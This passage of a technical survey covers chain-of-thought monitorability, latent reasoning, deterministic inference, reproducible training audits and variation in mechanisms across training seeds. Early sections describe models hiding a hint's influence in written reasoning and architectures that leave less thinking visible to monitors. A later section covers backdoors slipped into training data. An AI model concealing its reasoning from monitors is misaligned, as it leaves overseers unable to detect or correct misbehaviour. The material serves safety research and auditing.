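Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, training rewards only the results, and the developer uses the reasoning to look for problems. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly this way, by checking final answers to maths and coding questions. R1 acknowledged the professor more often than V3 did (59% to 7%), which fits the argument for not penalising reasoning, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

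Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning unintentionally. They have often trained non-reasoning models with reward models, which score a whole response for qualities that people like. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model, and its scores strongly favored responses that hid a hint's influence. In one example, it gave a confident but unfaithful response 9 points and an honest one 0. GPT-4o could not detect that the model giving the first response had switched its answer, and the second response looked confused.

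One drawback of the policy is that a developer who can see a model planning to cheat can't directly train the plan away without risking the loss of that evidence. Written reasoning also takes computation. In Young's experiments, the median length of a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model.

Written reasoning may not stay informative even if developers leave it alone. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures two abilities that could make reasoning harder to monitor: solving problems without writing anything, and controlling what the reasoning looks like when asked. Models that predict text better before further training are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training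 on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning, although an earlier OpenAI study found that control decreased with additional post-training. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, though it calls both measures imperfect.

### Training for a weaker reader

A developer can instead train a model to write solutions that a less capable reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

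The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check. Training only for correct answers gave higher accuracy, but people then made nearly twice as many errors checking the solutions as they did with less optimised ones. The team calls the accuracy lost by training for easy-to-check solutions a "legibility tax".

This method also shapes the written reasoning during training, but for a different purpose from the penalty in Google's run. If someone can check every step of a proof, it doesn't matter how the model found it. The method does not show whether the model had another reason for its answer, so it helps less with a loan refusal that depended on a postcode. It also needs problems with known answers, because training has to separate correct solutions from wrong ones that convince the verifier.

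A developer can combine the two policies by leaving the reasoning alone and training only the final answer to be checkable. The monitor would then read the reasoning, and the user would read the answer.

### Reasoning in vectors

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits. A model can't use all of that precision, but passing the hidden state on directly could still preserve much more information than a token does.

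Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of converting it to a token. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. The team used GPT-2 and tested it on school maths and on two kinds of logic puzzle, the second of which requires more planning. The numbers in brackets count the tokens or vectors that the model generated:

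| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 16.5% (2) | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) |
| Simpler logic puzzles | 93.8% (3) | 98.8% (93) | 99.8% (9) |
| Planning puzzles | 76.7% (8) | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) |

Using vectors cut the number of steps by about two thirds or more on every task. It greatly improved accuracy on the planning puzzles but lowered it by almost nine percentage points in maths. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

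Recurrent depth is a less drastic change, in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with recurrent depth. Extra loops improved its results on reasoning tests, up to an amount of computation comparable to that of a 50-billion-parameter model, but they also allow longer sequences of steps that never appear in the text.

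In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model, which improved performance but left less of the model's thinking visible. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

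If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its work on long problems, so it isn't reasoning entirely in vectors. But depth measures only how many steps a model can take in sequence, not how much it can accomplish in them, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. A direct test would compare how well monitors catch misbehaviour in models with and without the extra loops. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report how monitorable their models are.

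## Making training and inference exactly repeatable

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Most software stores numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A language model with fixed weights and no random sampling can still answer the same prompt in different ways, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines added eight numbers (1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives) in random orders. The true total is 0, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all very close to 0. Most numbers inside a language model come from sums of thousands of products, so a different order can slightly change every activation and logit.

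Such small changes matter when two tokens are nearly tied. If the top two logits are 14.2031 and 14.2030, a change of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that ran the same models on 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Accuracy on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, varied by up to 9%. On nearly every problem, the reasoning models' outputs diverged within about 100 tokens.

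The effect extends beyond ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs and found that they varied most when they were between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less near 0 or 1. The formula that converts logits to probabilities explains most of this pattern. A small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01δ at 0.99.

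### Why a busy server gives different answers

Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Some GPU programs use an operation called an atomic add, which adds up partial results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines points out that a language model typically uses no atomic adds when it computes an answer, so they are usually not why its answers vary, though this is a common explanation. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

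The order of the sums depends mainly on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. GPU programs (kernels) divide up the work differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers if the server is busier the second time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, which compute the same result for a request regardless of the other requests in its batch, all 1,000 answers were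 identical.

### Making each operation batch-invariant

Most operations in a transformer act on each number separately, so batch size doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines had to change the three operations that add numbers up: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

To normalise a hidden state, the kernel adds up the squares of the state's numbers. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can handle a whole hidden state on its own. An ordinary kernel splits each sum between several cores when the batch is too small to keep them all busy, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. The batch-invariant kernel never splits the sum. This leaves some cores idle on small batches, but those run quickly anyway.

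In a matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into square tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, while an Nvidia H100 has 132 cores. An ordinary kernel may split the sums to use the idle cores, or switch to different chip instructions for small batches. Thinking Machines used one configuration for every size, which made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with Nvidia's standard library.

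Attention is harder to make repeatable because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, which the server may process all at once or in several parts. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and the server has stored 80 tokens when 48 more arrive. Handling the stored and new tokens separately takes three blocks plus two, but handling all 128 together takes four, so the numbers are added in a different order. Thinking Machines solved this by adding the new tokens to the store before the kernel starts.

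For long texts, the kernel also has to divide attention sums between cores. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces according to the server's load, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

### What repeatable answers cost

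In a speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software.

Later that month, the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, cut the slowdown to an average of 34% on two of the three attention programs tested. The third slowed by about 48%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one test prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials without the new deterministic mode, and that every prompt produced only one with it. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

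SGLang's repeatable mode also works with random sampling. It computes the random numbers from a seed supplied with the request, so the same prompt and seed always give the same text, while changing the seed can change the text.

The slowdown has since shrunk further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026) reports speeds close to those of standard software. Its method lets the server choose between several batch-invariant kernels but prevents the choice from depending on the rest of the batch. The LLM-42 system generates text with fast ordinary kernels, periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. This slows responses only for users who ask for repeatable answers.

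### Changing the hardware

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same answer when the number of GPUs changes. Running a large model often involves splitting each matrix multiplication between GPUs, which then combine their partial sums. To add the numbers a to h, one GPU might start with a and add the others in turn. Two GPUs would compute a + b + c + d and e + f + g + h separately and then add the two totals, so rounding can produce a different result.

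Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, fix the order as a tree:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute half each, and four can compute a quarter each, without changing any of the additions. In a test of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, with 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, each problem produced 12 different outputs with ordinary kernels and an average of 7.9 with batch-invariant ones. Adding the tree reduced the number of different outputs to one, but generating text took 22–63% longer than with ordinary kernels.

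Different GPU models can also give different results because their fastest circuits for matrix multiplication round differently. Cooper and colleagues used slower circuits that follow a common arithmetic standard. The main matrix multiplications then gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU, although the method doesn't cover attention or normalisation. The team also traced an apparent hardware effect to the prompt template for one Llama model, which inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts.

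Whole numbers add up to the same exact total in any order, as long as the total isn't too large to store. Many services already round weights and activations to 8-bit integers to save time, but they then multiply the integer sums by scale factors, which reintroduces rounding. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, restricted the scale factors to powers of two, because multiplying by 2 or 4 normally changes only a floating-point number's exponent and needs no rounding. Before the change, two kernels produced different text for all eight test prompts. Afterwards, they produced the same text for all eight, in models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. All the tests ran on a single GPU.

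### Checking an answer by recomputing it

Someone who only wants to check a past answer may not need special kernels. In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that ordinary software repeats its outputs exactly when the following stay the same:

- the model of GPU
- the software versions
- the format in which the model's weights are stored
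- the way the model is divided between GPUs
- the batch size

Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their content never did. A model's operator would therefore mostly need to record fixed facts about its system, plus the batch size at each step.

One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose varying results Cankaya traced to atomic adds in the code that unpacks its compressed weights. Qwen3-8B's results also varied in one compressed format when the usual kernel was switched off. Cankaya tested only Nvidia GPUs and did not test training, where atomic adds are more common.

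An auditor doesn't need the same GPU either, because Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one attention block, all 71 million values matched the GPU's exactly. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

Emulation is slow, so the auditor would check only a random sample. If an operator misreports a share f of its records and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

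1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records are false and the auditor checks 3,200, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96%. But the 3,200 records in Cankaya's estimate come from 50 batches of 64 requests. If the operator falsified whole batches, the auditor would in effect have only 50 samples, and the chance would fall to about 5%. Sampling requests from many more batches would help, but the auditor would have to recompute more batches.

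The main purpose of this scheme is to verify agreements between governments or companies that don't trust each other. For example, if an operator secretly added requests to a batch, the rounding in the reported answers would usually change. Batch-invariant kernels would remove that evidence, so an auditor may prefer ordinary kernels.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Rounding can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate answers with a fast program such as vLLM, then use a separate training program to recompute the answers' probabilities and update the weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two programs give the same token different probabilities even with the same weights.

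The standard update assumes that answers appear as often as the training program's probabilities imply. Suppose a model can give answer A or B, with equal reward. The training program gives each a probability of 50%, but the generator produces A 60% of the time. In 100 samples, about 60 updates push towards A and 40 equally strong ones push towards B, so training makes A more likely although it is no better. Actual differences are usually far smaller, but they can add up over the thousands of tokens in a long answer. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a small difference can send a token to a different expert.

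One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the weights are 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 for A and 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for B, so A's 60 samples and B's 40 both count as 50. In long answers, weighting each token by its own ratio corrects for that token but not for the preceding text, which the generator also produced. Multiplying the ratios for the whole answer would correct for both, but the product can become very large or very small. If every ratio were 1.001, an answer of 4,000 tokens would get a weight of about 54. Developers therefore often cap the weights, which leaves some of the error in place.

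The other remedy is to make both programs compute exactly the same bits. Thinking Machines compared the options in one set of training runs. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through, around when the gap between the two programs' probabilities jumped. Training went smoothly with either importance weighting or exact agreement.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that small numerical differences between training and inference can cause training to collapse on their own. Exact agreement also improved results in some tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. It reached 73% accuracy with exact agreement, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a higher reward in fewer steps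 for a model of the same size, but training ran 2.4 times slower.

In a larger test, *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) nearly eliminated the mismatch in a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model but found no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps, and each step took 25% longer. The run may have been too short to show a gain, since the collapse at Thinking Machines came after about 318 steps. But Jiang also cites a run by the company Fireworks that collapsed after only about 20 steps, in which a safeguard had been discarding roughly 45% of the tokens because of the mismatch. A run with exact agreement stayed stable.

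The mismatch clearly harms some training runs, but exact numerical agreement isn't always necessary to fix it. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists less demanding alternatives, such as recording which experts the generator used and making the training program use the same ones. Exact numerical agreement also doesn't remove every difference. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several that rounding doesn't cause, such as the generator using older weights or the training program splitting the same text into different tokens.

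### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat exactly than answering a prompt. To calculate how each weight affects the loss, the program works backward through the network and sums contributions from many tokens, often using atomic adds, whose order can vary between runs. Fixing the order makes some cores wait for others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues) reports that this can reduce the speed of the backward calculation for attention by up to 37.9%, and proposes a more efficient schedule.

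LMSYS reports two reinforcement learning runs with identical results from start to finish. According to *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the documentation for another training program, verl, its deterministic mode usually reduces speed by 10–30% and is not recommended for production. DeepSeek, however, built repeatable kernels for every stage of training its V4 model and uses them to find faults and study stability.

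These methods repeat a run on the same kind of system, but outsiders who want to check a developer's work usually have different hardware. To address this, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, in September 2026. The paper *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone can replay a step of the model's training on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get exactly the same bits.

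Gensyn had to fix four things:

1. **Arithmetic.** Its software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It also standardises details on which chips differ. For example, Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do so too.
2. **Random numbers.** Each one depends only on the seed and its position in a sequence, not on which chip computes it or when.
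3. **Data order.** The training text forms one fixed sequence of numbered passages. With 48 GPUs, the first takes passages 0, 48, 96 and so on. Changing the number of GPUs changes which one reads a passage, but not which passages belong to a step.
4. **Communication.** The GPUs combine their results in a fixed order, so one device can later do the same additions one after another.

Gensyn published the data, the training code and, every 100 steps, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). It also published a hash for every step, a short code that would almost certainly change if any bit of the model did. To audit a step, a person's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, combines the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares the new hash with the published one.

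Most steps took the 48-GPU cluster 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes per step at the same speed per GPU. The whole run took 27.8 days of computing, which would be more than three and a half years on one GPU. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. Any steps they skip remain unverified.

### The price of Open-1B

Reproducible matrix multiplication was several times slower than the standard version, because RepOps can't choose the fastest method for each chip. Donaghy and colleagues compared the training speed of three versions of the model, in tokens per second:

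| | Standard software, 16-bit | Reproducible, 16-bit | Reproducible, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 48 GPUs | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

Gensyn used the 8-bit version, which was about five times slower than standard software on 48 GPUs. The gap was smaller than on 8 GPUs partly because a slow network slowed the standard version proportionally more. These figures exclude the time spent computing hashes. With a hash at every step, as in the real run, the speed fell to 169,400 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than standard software. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

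Model quality also suffered. Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic to make reproducible training faster, but the loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit run on the same data, meaning the model gave the right token roughly 18% less probability. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, though OLMo had trained on ten times as much text. Gensyn attributes the smaller amount of text to limited resources and the slow software.

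### What exact repetition is good for

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the stated data and code produce it. Open-1B makes this possible for a small model. If a developer secretly added training examples to create a backdoor, the replayed training step would give a different hash. Other ways of verifying training give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor, since a few examples may be enough to create one.

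The audit can't show whether the published data is harmful. A backdoor hidden among Open-1B's 400 billion training tokens would pass every check, because the replay would reproduce it exactly. Donaghy and colleagues say that auditing doesn't remove a model's biases. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's library for the arithmetic.

Repeatability has more immediate uses in debugging. Gensyn had to restart its run several times and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the originals. In an earlier attempt, the updates to the first part of the network had grown out of control after about 2,000 steps. The team changed one suspected cause at a time, including the attention kernel and the learning rate, until replacing the 8-bit layers solved the problem. With the data in a fixed order, differences between two such runs can't come from the training text.

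Exact repeatability also helps experiments on a model's internals, especially when an edit has a very small effect. A researcher using ordinary kernels should at least run the original and edited models with the same batch size.

A researcher could also remove one document from the training data, rerun the training and know that any change in the weights came from removing it. But removing almost any document would change the weights slightly, and later training steps could amplify the change. To find out whether the document had a consistent effect, the researcher would still need runs with other seeds, and those runs might produce different mechanisms.

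Exact repeatability does not show what a model's weights mean. Replaying all of Open-1B's training would reproduce its 1.6 billion weights but would not identify any features or circuits.

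## How much learned mechanisms vary between training runs

Repeating a training run exactly produces the same weights, including any features that arose by chance. Training with a new random seed usually produces different weights, even when the architecture, data and loss stay the same. The two models may score equally well on a test and still behave differently on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the loss don't determine a single model.

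Suppose a lender trains two networks with different seeds, and each correctly classifies 90% of past applicants. Their decisions are identical if they misclassify the same people, but can differ on up to 20% of applicants if they misclassify different people. They may disagree more about people unlike those in the test. For example, if nobody in the data owed more than $100,000, the loss never penalised either network for its predictions about someone who owes $150,000. Both networks belong to the same Rashomon set, and the lender can't tell from their scores which one to trust.

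### Seeds and rounding errors

A random seed usually sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two runs with the same seed can still differ if the arithmetic isn't repeatable. A rounding difference in one update slightly changes the next, and the runs can drift apart.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated this drift in small image-recognition networks. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. Both copies then trained deterministically on the same data in the same order. At the end, the team measured the loss barrier between the two sets of weights, A and B:

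barrier = the largest value of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B), for α between 0 and 1

If A and B each have a loss of 0.1 but their average has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. A barrier near zero means both copies ended training in the same low-loss region.

Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. Small changes made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights left any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. Fine-tuned language models showed some of the same patterns, although longer pretraining sometimes made them less stable.

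Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared whole pretraining runs. They retrained a 1-billion-parameter language model twice from its original seed, using ordinary, nondeterministic GPU arithmetic, and gave all the models the same safety training. The table shows how closely the finished models' results on a safety test correlated, after a correction for sampling noise:

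| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Rerunning with the same seed therefore produced most of the difference seen between seeds. The change in hardware and software after the original run explains little of this, because the two reruns shared both and correlated at only 0.851. In a related test, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no measurable difference. These comparisons involve very few base models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

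### How much the outputs differ

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed set the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. At any given size, nearly all the runs had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

Their individual answers agreed less well. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

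κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, two models would agree by chance 25% of the time, so a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Early in training, when the models were only starting to do better than chance, κ was higher, at about 0.7. The team suspects that the models all began with the same wrong answers.

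Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss and unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics began to look abnormal long before their accuracy fell.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' probabilities instead of their answers. They used five of the seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure was the KL divergence, which adds up p × log(p / q) over every possible next token, where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Training went through four phases:

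1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability.
2. By step 256, the models have learned how common each token is, and their predictions become more alike.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context, and their predictions move sharply apart.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

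The loss fell throughout the third phase, so the models were improving while they diverged. Suppose the next word is one of two options, and "dog" is right 80% of the time. Two untrained models both give it 50%. Later, one gives it 90% and the other 65%. Both predictions are now closer to the truth, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.17.

Models agreed most on common words and function words such as "the". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart after training than before it. The trend with size suggests that much larger models may differ less, but the largest models in the study had 410 million parameters.

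Chang and colleagues found that safety failures also occur in noticeably different cases across models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, even after identical safety training.

### What recurs inside the models

Mechanisms tend to appear at similar times in different training runs, but not always in the same place. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) looked for attention heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head attends from "lamb" back to "marinated", which shows that the lamb is food. They followed nine runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, each with a different random seed, through 154 checkpoints. In every run, attention to the helpful word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and layer 4 in the others.

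Rivière and Trott also disabled the two main heads in the original model, which made it worse at separating the meanings. In the nine seeds, they only tracked attention, so it isn't certain that the matching heads have the same effect in all of them.

Results were similar for a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, 36 models in all. These heads emerged at around step 1,000. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-token attention across every seed and size, but the heads' positions varied considerably more.

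In the four 3-million-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained, groups of tokens ended up in similar places on the models' maps, although the heads that carried out tasks such as induction differed between models. The team calls the shared arrangement a "body plan". The maps are similar mainly in overall shape, and the mapping method can distort distances.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how similar attention heads are across training runs in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 kinds of transformer with 2 to 12 layers, 50 times each for the smaller ones and 5 times each for those the size of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run, then averaged these best matches over all the runs. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but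 about 0.70 in layer 5. Choosing the best of several candidates inflates the scores, since even an unrelated head may match fairly well by chance.

Middle layers were generally the least stable, so a circuit found there may be harder to find in another model. Bali and colleagues report that weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads more consistent. Kwok and colleagues found that weight decay made their image networks less stable, but they measured the effect of small changes to a single run.

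Models can also represent similar information in different coordinates. In the earlier example, rotating the features "French" and "question" made a hidden state harder to read without changing the model's outputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model differ in roughly this way. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than guessing their average would. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to fit the first, the autoencoder captured 85–99% of their variation, almost as much as on its own model.

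This is good evidence that the models' activations have a similar overall geometry, but weaker evidence that the models share rare features, which contribute little to the total variation. Retraining only the autoencoder has a comparable effect. Individual features change between seeds, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the small subspaces they span recur.

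### What counts as the same circuit

Claims that mechanisms are universal are hard to assess unless it is clear what has to match. Trott distinguishes five kinds of match:

| Kind of match | What two models have in common | Evidence from different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some part does the same job | Previous-token heads appear in all four Pythia sizes |
| Developmental | The part appears at a similar time | Strong for previous-token heads |
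| Positional | The part is in a similar place | Mixed |
| Relational | The part works with similar other parts | Induction heads rely on previous-token heads |
| Configurational | The part uses similar weights or directions | Poor in McCann's models until the activations are rotated |

The training data largely determines which functions are useful for a model to learn. Almost any model of English text can lower its loss by keeping track of the previous token, so it isn't surprising that models learn to do this whatever the seed. The loss doesn't depend on which head does it. The heads in an eight-head layer can be arranged in 40,320 orders without changing the output, and a head in layer 3 may be as useful to later layers as one in layer 4.

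A general explanation can therefore hold for every training run even when a specific one doesn't. For example, all nine small Pythia models may have a head that connects an ambiguous noun to its adjective, but an instruction to disable head 2 in layer 3 is useful only for the model in which someone found that head.

Models trained from different seeds to do the same task can rely on their components to different degrees, even after their weights are aligned. McCann trained very small transformers, with about 104,000 parameters, to keep track of nested brackets. After aligning the weights of different seeds, McCann used one model to predict how much removing each component would affect another model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects, far below the 0.99 that McCann had set as the standard for a match.

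### What a fixed seed can show

When the arithmetic is repeatable, fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a result exactly, but it doesn't show whether the result is typical. If a researcher finds the key head of a small Pythia model in layer 3, it will be in layer 3 in every exact rerun, even though it is in layer 4 in about half of the runs with other seeds. Likewise, a developer who happened to choose one of the two bad 410-million-parameter runs would reproduce its failures every time.

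Training runs can show how common a mechanism is only if they could have turned out differently. If a share q of all possible runs have the mechanism, the chance of finding it in all n independent runs is qⁿ. When q is 70%, five runs will all have the mechanism about 17% of the time, so five matching runs are only modest evidence that it is universal. Twenty runs would all have it only about 0.08% of the time.

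Training a large model repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per run. This helps explain why most evidence on seeds comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Researchers can use less compute by varying the seed on small models, then repeating runs exactly to investigate any differences. Kwok and colleagues could attribute the divergence of two networks to a single weight only because everything else in the two runs was the same.

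### Whether a shared design makes explanations comparable

A shared architecture isn't enough to ensure that training runs learn the same mechanisms, since Pythia models of a given size have the same architecture and their mechanisms can still differ. It can help when the model and task are so simple that few good solutions exist. Gross and colleagues, for instance, could base their proofs for all 151 small transformers on one explanation.

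A shared concept library should help more directly, because every model trained with it has the same labeled concepts. If Guide Labs retrained Steerling with another seed and the same 33,732 labels, both models would have a concept called "tenancy law". A person could compare how much that concept added to the logit of "lease" in each model without first searching for matching features.

The two contributions might still differ. One model could add 2.7 through "tenancy law", while the other adds 1.0 through it and the rest through unlabelled concepts. The concept might also leak different extra information in each run. The 101,196 unlabelled concepts would need to be matched between runs, as sparse autoencoder features do. The layers that detect the concepts could also differ as much as those of any other transformer. The library would make these differences easier to see but wouldn't prevent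 them.

McCann's bracket models offer a partial test of whether sharing components makes models more alike. McCann trained one model, then gave its finished input and output layers to four others and kept those layers fixed while the rest of each model trained from a different seed. This reduced the largest mismatch between the models' aligned weights from about 7.5 to 0.5, still well above the 0.001 target for a match. Steering directions transferred well between models where the shared output layer determined their meaning, but elsewhere they could have the opposite of the intended effect.

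Sparse weights might also make models easier to compare, because they discourage arbitrary rotations, though different runs could still order their neurons differently.

To test directly how much a concept model's learned mechanisms vary between training runs, researchers could train several copies with the same concept library and different seeds. They would then check whether each concept responds to the same texts in every copy and whether removing it changes the same predictions by similar amounts. Guide Labs' published scores for Steerling-8B come from one full-scale training run, so they can't be used to check either.
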